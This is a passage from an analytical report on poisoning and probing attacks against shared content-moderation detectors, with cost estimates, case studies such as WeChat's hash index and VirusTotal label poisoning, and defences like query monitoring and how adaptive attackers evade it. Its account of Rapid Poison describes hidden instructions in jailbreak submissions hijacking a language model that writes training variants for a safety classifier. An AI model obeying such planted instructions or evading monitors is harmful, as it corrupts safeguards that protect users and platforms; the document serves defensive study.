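Appeals are also a skewed sample, even when everyone is honest. Sellers appeal when the marketplace blocks their photos, but nobody appeals when a prohibited photo gets through. If the provider trains only on successful appeals, every example from them is labeled "allowed", and the detector will tend to become more lenient. Rejected appeals add some examples labeled "prohibited", but examples of prohibited photos that the detector missed have to come from other sources, such as user reports or random checks of published photos.

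A provider should treat appeals carefully, as some more invented numbers illustrate. Suppose the detector flags 1% of the marketplace's photos, or 30,000 a month, and sellers appeal one flag in 20 and win one appeal in five. That gives 300 successful appeals a month. Fifty platforms of this size would produce 15,000, or 1.5% of the million training items if the provider used them all. Every successfully appealed photo would then enter the training data, while an ordinary upload would have a one in 150 chance.

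If an attacker appeals 200 correct flags on photos of counterfeit watches and the moderators wrongly accept one appeal in 20, the attacker gets ten wrong labels into the training data. Getting ten ordinary uploads selected would take about 1,500 uploads, and the provider would still have to mislabel them. The other 190 flags would close about 63 accounts under the marketplace's three-flag rule, at a cost of $126, or roughly $13 per wrong label.

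Ten wrong labels among a million training items may have no effect. They matter more if the training data contains only a few hundred photos of that type of watch, and more still if the provider gives corrected mistakes extra weight. Adding a second moderator who doesn't see the first one's decision would make the attack much harder. If each moderator erred independently in one case out of 20, only one appeal in 400 would produce a wrong label. The improvement would be smaller in practice because two moderators often find the same photo difficult.

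### Lists of known files

Platforms also recognise prohibited files by comparing uploads with a list of files already identified as prohibited. The list usually contains hashes, short codes that software calculates from each file. Adding a hash lets one person's upload determine what happens to another's, and the effect can be immediate because no model needs retraining. This isn't poisoning in the strict sense, since the detector doesn't change.

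A list can match files exactly or approximately. Tramèr and colleagues compared the two methods on images from ten news websites, using 12 stored versions of a logo that marks online advertising. Exact matching missed 33 of the 41 logos but wrongly matched none of the 824 other images. Approximate matching, which compared the rough pattern of light and dark areas, missed only three logos and wrongly matched three other images. The test was small and used a simple logo, but the trade-off applies to moderation lists too. If a file is listed by mistake, exact matching blocks only copies of that file, but approximate matching may also block similar photos.

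How far the damage spreads depends on who shares the list. If a false report puts a rival's product photo on a list that all 50 platforms use, the photo disappears from all of them, whereas a single bad item among a million would hardly affect the shared model. Microsoft keeps each customer's blocklist separate and doesn't use the entries to improve its models, so a bad entry affects only the platform that added it. Customers can also delete entries.

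The clearest case of one group's files affecting another group comes from WeChat, the messaging app of the Chinese company Tencent. WeChat blocks politically sensitive files for accounts registered with a mainland Chinese phone number. When its software classifies a file as sensitive, it adds the file's hash to an index and from then on blocks exact copies as soon as anyone sends them to or from such an account. Citizen Lab's *We Chat, They Watch* (2020) investigated whether files exchanged only between foreign accounts were also added to this index.

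The researchers first tested documents. WeChat could not yet recognise a new sensitive document on arrival, and more than 100 had all reached a Chinese account on the first attempt. The researchers then sent three new documents between Canadian accounts before sending them to the Chinese account, and WeChat blocked all three. Images required more tests because WeChat sometimes recognised a new one immediately. It blocked 49 of 60 images sent straight to the Chinese account, and all 60 that Canadian accounts had exchanged a minute earlier. A difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

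A further experiment removed most of the remaining doubt. WeChat used MD5, a hash function with a known weakness that makes it possible to create different images with the same hash. The researchers prepared harmless images that shared their hashes with sensitive ones. After the Canadian accounts had exchanged the sensitive images, WeChat blocked all 20 harmless images sent to the Chinese account. In the control test, where nobody had sent the sensitive images, it blocked none of 20. Since the images themselves were harmless, WeChat must have reacted to their hashes.

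Citizen Lab describes the foreign users' files as training WeChat's censorship system, but the experiments show WeChat adding files to an index, not retraining a model. WeChat also differs from the marketplace because Tencent runs both the platform and the screening. The tests ran from November 2019 to January 2020, so WeChat may work differently now. The tests do show that the people who supply the files need not be the ones whose messages are blocked. WeChat delivered the foreign accounts' own messages normally, so their users saw no sign of the blocking. The harmless images also show that a weak hash function can get innocent files blocked, although a provider can avoid this problem by using a function without known collisions.

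Recalling a file did not stop WeChat from blocking it later. In ten tests, half of them with a Belgian account, the researchers sent a sensitive document between foreign accounts, recalled it immediately, and sent it to the Chinese account an hour later. WeChat blocked it every time. Tencent's published policies did not make clear to users that their files could lead to such blocking, and the company did not answer Citizen Lab's questions about it. A marketplace that shares a hash list with other platforms faces the same difficulty when a seller withdraws a photo or wins an appeal. Deleting the marketplace's copy of the photo leaves the hash on the shared list, so someone has to remove the hash too.

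## What poisoned uploads do to a detector

Poisoning can make a detector less accurate in general, make it flag harmless content the attacker has chosen, or make it miss prohibited content the attacker wants to publish. At the marketplace, a vandal would be content with a general loss of accuracy. A seller with a grudge would want false positives on a rival's listings, and a seller of counterfeit watches would want false negatives on watches.

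A provider notices a general loss of accuracy fairly easily, because it affects ordinary test photos and brings complaints from all 50 platforms. False positives on one rival's teapots barely change average accuracy, and only the rival is likely to complain, in appeals that look like everyone else's. False negatives on counterfeit watches may bring no complaints, since the seller is satisfied and many buyers can't tell the watches are fake.

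Poisoning that makes a detector block legitimate uploads can also lead to harmful ones getting through. Nelson and colleagues point out that a spammer can gain from a filter that blocks too much legitimate mail, because its users switch it off and then see the spam. The marketplace is unlikely to switch off its screening, but if the detector wrongly blocked 5% of its photos, or 5,000 a day, the marketplace would probably raise the detector's threshold, which would let through some photos of weapons that it used to block.

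### How a correct label can teach the wrong lesson

An uploader can poison a detector without controlling the labels, because the detector trains on everything in a photo, including parts unrelated to why it is prohibited. Suppose a seller uploads photos of handguns next to a rival's distinctive teapot, and the provider's labellers correctly label the photos as showing weapons. If most of the training photos that show this teapot also show a gun, the detector may treat the teapot as a sign of a weapon. The rival's ordinary teapot listings would then get higher weapon scores.

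The classic demonstration is the 2008 experiment by Nelson and colleagues on SpamBayes, a free spam filter. They assumed that an organisation filters everyone's mail with one model and retrains it regularly on the mail it receives. The attacker could write the text of the attack emails but not their headers, and these emails all entered the training data correctly labelled as spam.

SpamBayes gives each word a score based on the training emails that contain it. Leaving out a correction for rare words, the score is

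score = share of spam with the word ÷ (share of spam with the word + share of legitimate mail with the word)

A score near 0 means the word occurs almost only in legitimate mail, and a score near 1 means it occurs almost only in spam. The filter combines the scores of the most informative words in an email.

In a hypothetical training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails, the word "meeting" occurs in 200 legitimate emails and 10 spam emails, so it scores 0.05. The word "thermostat" occurs in 20 legitimate emails and one spam email, so it also scores 0.05. If an attacker adds 100 spam emails that contain both words, "meeting" rises to 0.35 and "thermostat" to 0.83. The rarer word's score rises much more because the attacker's emails far outnumber the legitimate ones that contain it. For the same reason, it would be easier to get a detector to flag a rival's unusual teapot than a plain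 white plate.

In one experiment, 101 attack emails in a training set of 10,000 made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. They had little effect on how it classified spam.

The 1% rate understates what the attacker contributed, as Nelson and colleagues acknowledge. They filled each attack email with tens of thousands of common words. 204 attack emails contained 6.4 times as many words as the whole original training set, so 101 must have contained about three times as many, making up roughly three quarters of the combined training data by word count. An attacker can't stuff a photo this way, because a service usually resizes every photo before the detector processes it.

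A more focused version of the attack works without giant emails. Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who wants to keep rivals' bids from reaching a customer, so the contractor sends the customer spam that mentions the rivals' names and products. They tested this on 20 legitimate emails, adding 300 attack emails to an inbox of 5,000. An attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target email changed its classification in 60% of cases. With 100 attack emails and half of the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. A seller targeting a rival's listing would not have to guess its words, as the contractor does with a private email, because the seller can read the listing.

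SpamBayes is unusually easy to mislead because it scores every word separately. Modern image detectors combine features in more complicated ways, so the 2008 numbers are mainly of historical interest.

### Labels supplied by other software

An attacker may be able to get training data mislabeled by fooling the software that labels it. VirusTotal, a service that scans submitted files with more than 70 antivirus engines, is a common source of such labels. People who build malware detectors download files from it and label each one malicious if enough engines flag it.

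Lan, Demetrio and colleagues showed in *Trust Under Siege* (2026) that an attacker can use this practice to get harmless Android apps recorded as malware. They added an inactive fragment of known malware to each app, which still worked exactly as before. The antivirus engines recognised the fragment and flagged the app. The researchers uploaded 160 such apps to VirusTotal, and all were flagged, by an average of 13 of the 62 engines. No engine flagged any of the 20,284 apps that they repackaged and submitted without a fragment, so the fragments must have caused the alarms.

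The attack targets detectors that somebody later trains on the engines' verdicts. It does not change the engines, and Lan and colleagues do not assume that antivirus companies retrain their main products on files from VirusTotal. The engines' verdict is even defensible, since the file does contain a piece of malware, but it is wrong as an answer to whether the app is dangerous, which is what the detector's developer wants to know. A moderator's correction for a permitted hunting knife has the same flaw.

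Lan and colleagues simulated the rest of the attack, because more uploads would have contaminated a database that other people use. They collected about 40,000 apps, half of them malware, and trained detectors on 80% of them after mislabelling some of the harmless ones. The table below includes Drebin, MaMaDroid and MalScan, which are published methods of turning an app into numbers a model can process. The percentages are the share of malware each detector caught when the researchers set its threshold to flag one harmless app in 1,000.

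| Detector | No poisoning | 1% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear model | 60.1% | 56.9% | 39.7% |
| Drebin, boosted decision trees | 85.2% | 83.9% | 76.8% |
| Drebin, neural network | 54.9% | 43.3% | 6.2% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 60.0% | 56.4% | 50.1% |
| MalScan, random forest | 67.8% | 66.0% | 62.8% |

The paper's introduction gives the damage from 1% poisoning as 15% in this low-false-positive setting. The detailed results show smaller losses, from 1.3 to 11.6 percentage points, and only the neural network lost more than four. Its results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 13.5 points even without poisoning. One reason may be that the test included only about 4,150 harmless apps, so a threshold that flags one in 1,000 depends on the four or so that score highest. When the researchers allowed one false positive in 100, no detector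 lost more than two points at 1% poisoning.

Getting one chosen app flagged took much less poisoning. Lan and colleagues added five slightly altered copies of TikTok, labelled as malware, to the training data, where they made up 0.015% of the total. At the threshold that allows one false positive in 100, four of the five detectors then flagged the genuine TikTok app in every run, and the neural network did so in 80% of runs. The detectors' overall accuracy hardly changed, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the poisoning.

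At the stricter threshold, the results varied widely by model. The two random forests still flagged TikTok in 80% and 90% of runs with five copies. The boosted trees never flagged it with five copies and needed 100 to reach 80%. The linear model never flagged it, even with 1,000 copies. A platform that acts only on very high scores may therefore be safer from this kind of attack, depending on which model it uses. The test covered only one app, and the researchers altered the numbers that describe it instead of building and submitting real copies.

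Software can make the opposite mistake and record malware as harmless. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) used automatic tools to alter real Windows malware so that detectors would miss it. They then tested what happens if a developer lets another classifier label the altered files and trains a new detector on them. They varied the share of altered files in the training data from 0.1% to 20%, and the share of those files with a wrong label from none to all. They tried every combination on two collections of malware, training 198 detectors in total.

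On one collection, the unpoisoned detector missed 26.1% of altered malware. After Košťál and Jureček replaced 0.5% of its training data with altered files, all labelled harmless, it missed 92.8%. Its F1 score, which combines how much malware a detector catches with how often its alarms are right, stayed at 0.996 on ordinary test files. A provider that checked only this score would have seen no reason to hold back the new version.

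Altered files with correct labels made the detector better at catching altered malware. On the same collection, they still helped when a tenth of them had wrong labels but did harm when a fifth did. On the other collection, which is more varied, they helped even with a fifth mislabelled.

When a provider's detector labels its own training data, the error rate that matters is the one on uploads designed to evade the detector. That rate may be close to 100%. A second detector could lower it enough to make these uploads useful training examples.

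The jump from 26.1% to 92.8% is probably a poor guide to how poisoning would affect a good commercial detector. Košťál and Jureček's detector had overfit its own collection, catching 99.2% of the malware there but only 27.5% in the other collection. They also set the share of wrong labels by hand, without a real labelling classifier, and the malware in the test came from the same tools as the poison. On the more varied collection, the unpoisoned detector already missed 72.9% of altered malware, so it had much less room to get worse.

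### Poisoned text classifiers

Among these experiments, a study of comment moderation comes closest to upload screening. Enneifer, Baccini and colleagues (2025), in *The perils of stealthy data poisoning attacks in misogynistic content moderation*, tried to make a classifier miss particular misogynistic comments. They looked for training examples that pulled the classifier away from the right answer on a chosen comment, then added copies or paraphrases of them to the training data. On two datasets, a small fraction of such additions could be enough to make the classifier miss the comment, and its performance on other comments barely changed.

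The attack also worked across different models, so an attacker may not need to know which one the provider uses. But choosing the examples requires access to training data, and an ordinary uploader doesn't have access to a commercial provider's. A company insider, or someone who knows which public dataset the provider started from, would be in a better position.

The most striking recent results concern a classifier that screens requests to a chatbot rather than user uploads. It is meant to catch jailbreaks, which are requests written to get the chatbot to ignore its safety rules. Because people keep inventing new jailbreaks, some developers quickly retrain their classifiers on the latest ones. In a scheme called Rapid Response, a language model writes several variants of each new jailbreak, and the developer retrains the classifier on these variants and ordinary requests. *Rapid Poison*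 (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's safeguards use this scheme.

In the experiment, a model turned 900 collected jailbreaks into about 3,000 variants. The training set combined these with 3,000 ordinary requests. Each submission produced about three training items, so an attacker needed only 18 submissions to poison 1% of the set. Hidden instructions in those submissions led the model to write harmless requests with a feature the attacker had chosen. Because these requests came from a jailbreak, they were labeled unsafe in the training data.

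Huang and colleagues first chose the format of a request as the feature. Without poisoning, the classifier flagged practically none of the harmless requests. After an attack on multiple-choice questions, it flagged every harmless multiple-choice question. Attacks on three formats that programs use to store or display text had the same result, and after an attack on plain text, the classifier flagged 90.5% of harmless plain-text requests. An attack on one format usually had little effect on the others.

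Subjects and names were harder to isolate. In attacks on five academic subjects, the classifier flagged an average of 77.8% of harmless questions on the chosen subject, ranging from 47% for school biology to 98% for professional law. It also flagged 4.7% of questions on other subjects. After an attack on the name "ChatGPT", it flagged at least 95% of harmless requests that mentioned ChatGPT but fewer than 20% of those that mentioned a competing chatbot. The paper's figures for everyday requests of all kinds are hard to reconcile. The introduction reports that up to 88% were flagged at 1% poisoning, while the results for four sets of such requests show 39% to 50% at 5%.

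At the same poisoning rate, Huang and colleagues could also make the classifier miss up to 96% of harmful requests in their tests.

The high false-positive rates depend on the hidden instructions. When Huang and colleagues added a chatbot's name to the jailbreaks without trying to take over the variant-writing model, the classifier flagged only 6% to 9.5% of harmless requests with that name. These jailbreaks resemble the photos of guns next to a rival's teapot, because both combine prohibited content with an innocent feature, so the lower rates are the better guide for a provider that screens photos. At those rates, a rival might still lose one listing in 10 or 15.

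Providers of image detectors often multiply rare training examples too, for instance by cropping or mirroring them. Like the variants, these copies increase the attacker's share of the training data. But they still show what the attacker uploaded, because a program that crops or mirrors photos can't follow instructions hidden in them. A provider that uses a language model to write more examples of hate speech is more exposed, because the model might follow such instructions.

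### What the rates would mean for a shared model

The number of uploads an attacker would need to match the poisoning rates in small experiments depends on how the hypothetical provider selects its million training items. A random draw would take one upload in 150. Since the detector flags 1% of photos, that draw would contain only 10,000 flagged ones, and the provider would probably want more. Lan et al. and Huang et al. both trained on sets in which half of the items were malicious or unsafe. To match that proportion, the provider would need half a million flagged photos, or one in three of the flagged photos it receives.

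The table applies some of the experimental rates to both ways of selecting items. It assumes that the provider gives every item the label the attacker expects, so the real numbers would be higher.

| Rate from the experiments | Items in a million | Uploads needed, random draw | Uploads needed, half flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, flagged (SpamBayes) | 10,000 | 1,500,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.5%, recorded as allowed (Windows malware) | 5,000 | 750,000 | About 1,500,000 |
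| 0.015%, flagged (TikTok) | 150 | 22,500 | 450 |

Choosing more flagged photos for training gives the detector better examples of prohibited content, but it also makes each of the attacker's flagged photos 50 times as likely to be included. It roughly halves that chance for uploads that pass as allowed.

An attacker whose uploads have to be flagged also loses an account after every three flags, under the marketplace's rule. At $2 for each new account, 1,500,000 flagged uploads would cost $1 million, 30,000 would cost $20,000, and the 450 in the bottom row would cost $300. On these invented numbers, ruining a shared detector for everyone would be expensive and conspicuous, while an attack on a single rival would be affordable.

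Even $300 may be too high an estimate for a single target. Lan and colleagues' five copies worked because they resembled the target, so five might also be enough in a much larger training set if it contained few other photos like the rival's. In that case, 15 flagged uploads and five accounts would be enough. But a larger and more varied training set might instead weaken the copies' effect. Lan and colleagues ran this test with only one size of training set, so their results don't show which would happen.

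### Suspected poisoning outside the laboratory

The best-known recorded case of suspected poisoning through uploads concerns VirusTotal. According to AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Somebody had submitted many samples of it to VirusTotal within a short time. The samples contained the same text strings, their code was 74% to 98% similar, and all had the same compile time (when source code is turned into a program). The researchers concluded that somebody had used a code-rewriting tool to make many variants of one original file.

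MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, recorded the case earlier and added that several antivirus vendors had started to classify the variants as ransomware, even though most of the variants would not run. Its entry lists the poisoning of the vendors' machine-learning models as the last step of the attack but gives no evidence for that step, and the source field reads "None". The AVID entry isn't independent support, since it credits the same McAfee team.

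The observations make it very likely that somebody produced the variants on purpose, but they don't show why. The person may have wanted to poison detectors, test which variants the antivirus engines would miss, or try out the tool. It is also unclear whether the labels were wrong in a harmful way. A broken copy of ransomware is still mostly ransomware code, and training on it might even help a detector recognise the next variant, as training on correctly labelled files did in Košťál and Jureček's experiment. To show damage, a vendor would have to find that its model made more mistakes after training on the variants than before. Neither record mentions such a comparison.

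In the August 2015 Reuters article *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals*, Menn (2015) reported that two former employees of Kaspersky Lab had accused the Moscow company of tricking competitors' software into classifying harmless files as malicious. They named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets and said that some of the products had deleted or disabled important files on customers' computers. The alleged activity peaked between 2009 and 2013, according to the summary in Dark Reading's *Reuters* (2015).

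The former employees described doctored files that resembled common harmless ones closely enough for a competitor's product to confuse the two. Once the competitor classified a doctored file as malicious, its product could also flag the harmless original. The method relied on companies accepting each other's detections without checking them. It needn't have involved any retraining, so it is closer to adding a false entry to a shared list of known files than to poisoning a model.

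Kaspersky Lab denied the accusation. Its founder, Eugene Kaspersky, called the story "complete BS", according to Krebs on Security (2015). The company said it had been a victim itself. According to Reuters, it said an unknown third party had manipulated it in November 2012 into misclassifying files from the Chinese company Tencent, the Russian company Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam. Kaspersky Lab (2015) also said that leading antivirus vendors had met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to discuss the incidents, and that it was still unclear who was responsible.

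There is decent evidence that somebody planted false positives. Kaspersky Lab, which had reason to dispute Reuters' story, confirms that bad files on VirusTotal caused false detections at several companies in 2012. According to Slashdot's *Former Employees Accuse Kaspersky Lab of Faking Malware*, the companies that Menn named declined to comment on the new allegations but had said earlier that somebody tried to induce false positives in their software.

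The evidence against Kaspersky Lab is much weaker. It rests on two anonymous former employees. *Report claims Kaspersky faked malware to trip up competitors' products*, a press account from the same day, noted that Reuters gave few specifics about, for example, which files were involved. The chief executive of Dr.Web, Kaspersky Lab's main Russian competitor, told Krebs on Security that both companies had run experiments to expose vendors who blindly accepted shared detections. Such experiments could look like sabotage to an employee who saw only part of them, or could have served as cover for actual sabotage.

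The size of the damage is also hard to assess, security executives told Reuters, because antivirus software produces false positives for many reasons and companies often catch a mistake after it has affected only a few customers.

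## Limiting what uploaders can learn

A platform and its provider can both make probing slower and more expensive, but neither can prevent it altogether. The platform controls what uploaders see and how easily they get accounts. The provider decides who may buy its service, and only the provider can compare uploads from all 50 platforms.

### What the platform can do

The least disruptive measure is to hide the detector's scores, because honest sellers hardly need them. A seller wants to know which rule the knife photo broke rather than its score of 85. Bursztein advises companies to give as little feedback as possible, to delay it, and to leave out confidence values and detailed error codes. Scores can also leak by accident, as Proofpoint's did, so the marketplace should check what its pages and apps transmit as well as what they display. Hiding scores may also make probers easier to catch.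 *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) mentions some evidence that attackers who see scores are harder to detect.

The marketplace can give reasons for a block that are coarser than the detector's classes. If the detector distinguishes 40 classes and the marketplace picks its reasons from a list of eight rules, a reason carries at most 3 bits instead of 5.3. Naming the rule usually reveals little, because someone who uploads a photo of a handgun already expects the answer "weapons". An unexpected reason reveals more. If the marketplace blocks a photo of a watch as a weapon, a prober has found a weakness in the detector, but this is also when an honest seller most needs the explanation.

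Delaying answers slows attackers who have to see each answer before they can prepare the next photo. At one second per answer, 400 photos take less than seven minutes. At ten minutes per answer they take almost three days, and if the marketplace announces its decisions once a day they take more than a year. An attacker who can learn from 20 variants at a time needs only 20 daily batches, but that still takes up most of the month between detector releases.

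The delay has to apply to approvals as well as blocks. If the marketplace publishes allowed photos at once and sends block notices the next day, a seller whose photo hasn't appeared after a minute can guess that it was blocked. But the great majority of photos are harmless, and delaying them holds up sellers who want to sell something that day. A reasonable compromise is to delay decisions only for new accounts, because an honest seller then waits only once, while an attacker has to wait again with every replacement account.

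A limit on uploads per account would do little to stop the attacker in the earlier cost example, who needed 27 accounts for 400 photos anyway. Even at 20 photos a day per account, those accounts could together send 540 a day. Raising the price of an account from $2 to $20 would help much more, because it would raise the attacker's total cost from $58 to $544. Upload limits matter more against attacks that avoid flags by making about a million unflagged queries, which would take 1,000 accounts 50 days at 20 photos a day each.

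To make accounts more expensive, a platform can ask for a phone number, a valid credit card or a fee, as Chen and colleagues suggest. This is easier for the marketplace, which already needs sellers' bank details to pay them. But such requirements exclude some honest people, and they don't stop attackers who buy or steal existing accounts. Bursztein warns that widespread limits per account and per internet address have fed a black market in accounts and addresses. An old account that suddenly behaves differently therefore deserves the same caution as a new one.

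### What the provider can do about its own customers

An attacker who opens an account with the provider avoids all of these measures. The provider can ask new customers for a company registration, a working website and a payment method in the company's name, and raise their limits gradually as they build a record. This vetting would add days of paperwork to an attack that cost $4 in the earlier example. A determined attacker could still set up a company or buy access through a reseller, so resellers would have to apply the same checks.

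A provider can't hide scores from all its customers, because platforms use them to set thresholds. It could give trial customers only a verdict or a few broad levels, and reserve exact scores for established ones. It could also alter the scores slightly to mislead an attacker who follows them. Chen et al. (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, tested this on an image classifier under an attack with 2,500 queries per image. The classifier still got 80.6% of images right, compared with 67.4% for the best earlier defence, and the alteration did not reduce its normal accuracy. Altering scores works only against attackers who use them, and a platform that blocks everything above 80 should check that an altered 80 means the same as an unaltered one.

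### Watching for series of similar uploads

Someone who adjusts a photo step by step has to submit many versions of it, and a provider can look for such a series, which is called query monitoring. The provider computes a fingerprint of each upload and compares it with those of recent uploads. If it finds a close match, it refuses to answer or sends the photo to a reviewer.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) introduced a version fast enough for a large service. The system first shifts a photo's colour values by secret random amounts and rounds them, so that tiny changes mostly disappear. It then moves a short window along the pixels, computes a one-way hash of the contents at each position, and keeps 50 of the thousands of hashes as the photo's fingerprint. Slightly altered copies of a photo share most of their hashes, while unrelated photos share hardly any, so Blacklight treats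 a new photo as part of an attack if its fingerprint shares more than 25 hashes with that of any earlier photo.

Blacklight rejects a suspicious query but doesn't close the account that sent it. Li and colleagues chose this response because a false alarm then denies an honest user only one answer, and because closing an account does little against attackers who have others. They also considered sending attackers misleading answers, but this would take more computing and record-keeping.

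Researchers tested Blacklight with eight attacks on each of four image classifiers. Without Blacklight, a typical attack needed thousands or tens of thousands of queries. Blacklight detected every attack, usually after two to eight queries and never after more than 42. For seven of the eight attacks, it detected more than 96% of the queries. When it rejected the queries it detected, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

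Blacklight needs modest storage and computing time. A million fingerprints take up about 2 GB, so the hypothetical provider, which receives 5 million photos a day, would need 10 GB for each day of fingerprints it keeps. Blacklight takes about 20 milliseconds per ordinary-sized photo on a graphics processor.

False alarms are a bigger drawback. Blacklight wrongly flagged 0.37% of a million varied photos. Li and colleagues also tested it on 80,000 Flickr photos for each of 20 search words, and the rate again averaged 0.37%, ranging from 0.03% for flies to 1.01% for snails. The rate for video frames was 1.74%. At 0.37%, the marketplace would get 370 false alarms a day, more than three times as many as from a detector that wrongly flags one photo in 1,000.

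The false alarm rate on a marketplace could well be higher. Many sellers photograph everything on the same table, and an honest seller whose photo has just been blocked will probably crop it and try again, which looks like probing. Dealers also reuse manufacturers' pictures. Li and colleagues removed exact copies before counting false alarms, and a provider can usually ignore them too, because the same model gives the same photo the same answer and the sender learns nothing new. For close variants, a provider could sensibly start by sending the photo to a reviewer, and refuse to answer only if the series continues.

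Blacklight's perfect detection rate also depends on the alterations being small, about 5% of the colour range. A seller of prohibited goods may accept much more visible changes, as long as buyers can still recognise the product. When Li and colleagues allowed changes of 20% on small images, Blacklight detected only 40% of attempts with two of the five attacks they tried. Requiring 15 matching hashes instead of 25 raised detection to 95% for one of these two attacks but left it at 40% for the other, and Blacklight then flagged 0.74% of harmless images.

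Query monitoring doesn't protect well against model extraction either. An uploader can train a copy of the detector on its answers to photos that don't resemble each other, then develop an attack on the copy, so the provider never receives the series of similar photos that monitoring looks for.

### Newer monitoring systems

*Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that attackers who adapted to the monitoring later defeated Blacklight and similar systems in most tests. The 2024 paper proposes a system that links each new query to the most similar earlier ones and examines the pattern the whole group forms. An attack tends to produce a tree, with many variants around one image and then many around the next, while harmless queries form no such structure. In the paper's tests, adaptive attacks succeeded 4.08% of the time against this system, compared with 77.63% against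 Blacklight, and the system wrongly flagged 0.04% of harmless queries.

*Mind the Gap* (Park, McLaughlin and Alouani, 2025) instead examines how each query differs from the one before. The idea is that an attack method changes images in a characteristic way, whatever the images show.

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, try to reduce false alarms. Their system finds groups of similar photos and checks whether the classifier's scores for them follow a trend. Scores for stills from a fixed camera vary without direction, but scores for an attacker's photos drift as the attacker gets closer to the goal. The provider can run this check even if it never reveals the scores.

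On photos of ordinary size, Lee and colleagues report an average detection rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of 6% for their system, compared with 91% and 42% for Blacklight at its recommended settings. Both false-positive rates are far above the 0.37% reported in the Blacklight paper, partly because more than a quarter of the test images were camera stills. It is also unclear what the figures measure, because Lee and colleagues define both rates as shares of the flagged queries, which should add up to 100%. Their system needed an average of 45 queries to detect an attack, which is slower than Blacklight.

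The strongest claims for newer systems have not held up. In *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Ali, Azad and colleagues tested a system from Li and Zhang's team, one from Park's team, and a third called AdvQDet. Adaptive attackers could still defeat all three in a substantial share of cases. AdvQDet also had trouble with images that naturally look alike. On German traffic signs, it mistook 91% of the images of 30 km/h signs for variants of a different sign. A stricter definition of similarity reduced this to 32%.

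*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* describes how a monitor that accepts looser matches catches more attacks but also flags more harmless uploads. A provider can add some protection by randomly cropping each photo before the detector classifies it. In the hardest test by Ali and colleagues, this reduced the attack's success rate against AdvQDet from 75.5% to 49%. However, the same photo may then get slightly different scores, which a platform would notice near its threshold.

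### When accounts are cheap

The earliest of these monitors kept a separate history for each account. Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed closing an account once its uploads looked too similar, and judged the defence by how many accounts an attacker would use up. They also suggested waiting for a random number of further queries before closing the account, so that the attacker couldn't tell which query had triggered the detection.

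Monitoring accounts and closing suspicious ones works if new accounts are expensive. Li, Shan and colleagues tested two account-based monitors against an attacker who switched to a new account after each closure. The monitors took about 52 and 111 queries to first detect the attack, and they caught only 0.8% to 2.1% of its queries. The attacks succeeded as often as they would have without monitoring. In one example, the attacker got answers to 322 of 328 queries and needed six replacement accounts, which would have cost $12 at the marketplace's invented price of $2 each.

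Blacklight avoids this problem because it compares every photo with all the others, whoever sent them. But this comparison doesn't show whether 40 similar photos came from one persistent seller or from 40 dealers with the same supplier. A pseudonymous uploader identifier, the stable account code suggested earlier, would help distinguish the two cases. The marketplace could calculate the code from the account number with a secret key, and the provider could then tell the marketplace which account to examine.

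Permanent codes put uploaders' privacy at risk because the provider could assemble everything a person has tried to post over the years, including nude or politically sensitive photos. Anyone who obtained both the provider's records and the marketplace's key could attach names to those records. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally treats such codes as personal data as long as someone can link them back to a person. Each platform can reduce the risk by using its own key and changing it every month, and the provider can delete its records after a few days.

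Deleting records also stops the monitor from comparing new uploads with the deleted ones. Li, Shan and colleagues estimated that the fastest attack would take about three years if the attacker waited for Blacklight's daily deletion after every rejection. Ali and colleagues consider regular deletion a weakness that persistent attackers can exploit, so the three-year estimate is probably too high.

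A platform could get much of the benefit without sending any identifier. The provider would add a warning to its answer, such as "close variant of a recent photo", and the platform would count the warnings for each account. The provider should offer these warnings only to customers it has vetted, because an attacker with a customer account would find them useful.

Neither method links an attacker's 27 accounts to each other. The marketplace can sometimes link them, for example when several accounts share a bank account or a device, and it could give such accounts a common code. Otherwise the provider has to look for accounts that behave alike. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) tested this on chatbot traffic, where groups of accounts worked together to copy a model. One version of the monitor caught every week's simple campaigns but only 46% to 48%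 of campaigns that mixed in ordinary requests. It raised no false alarms in 960 samples of normal traffic, but it flagged a harmless evaluation project run from ten accounts 97% of the time, so a provider should ask for an explanation before it blocks anyone. Results may differ for photo uploads, because sellers' photos don't vary in the same ways as chatbot requests.

### Combining independent signals

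A seller who has learned to get a photo past the detector still has to pass the marketplace's other checks. Bursztein recommends combining classifiers with reputation, fixed rules and a search for unusual behaviour, and gives Gmail's spam filter as an example. The marketplace could consider the listing's text, the price, the account's age and earlier complaints from buyers. If an altered photo of a counterfeit watch passes the detector 90% of the time, and the other checks independently catch half of such listings, the seller succeeds only 45% of the time.

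The provider can add signals that no single platform has, such as the same photo appearing on ten platforms within an hour. The signals need to be independent, and a second image detector may not be independent of the first. But a price far below the usual one remains suspicious however the seller edits the photo.

Basing each decision on several signals also makes probing less informative. If the marketplace blocks a photo, the seller can't easily tell whether the image, the price or the new account caused the block. This uncertainty is unfair to honest sellers, who can't correct a mistake without knowing what it was.

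### What the law requires platforms to explain

In the EU, a platform can't withhold all information about its moderation decisions from uploaders. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give users a clear and specific statement of reasons when they remove content, make it less visible or suspend an account because the content is illegal or breaks the service's rules. The statement must name the rule or law, explain why the content breaks it and describe the facts behind the decision. It must also tell the user whether software was used to detect the content or make the decision, and how to challenge the decision.

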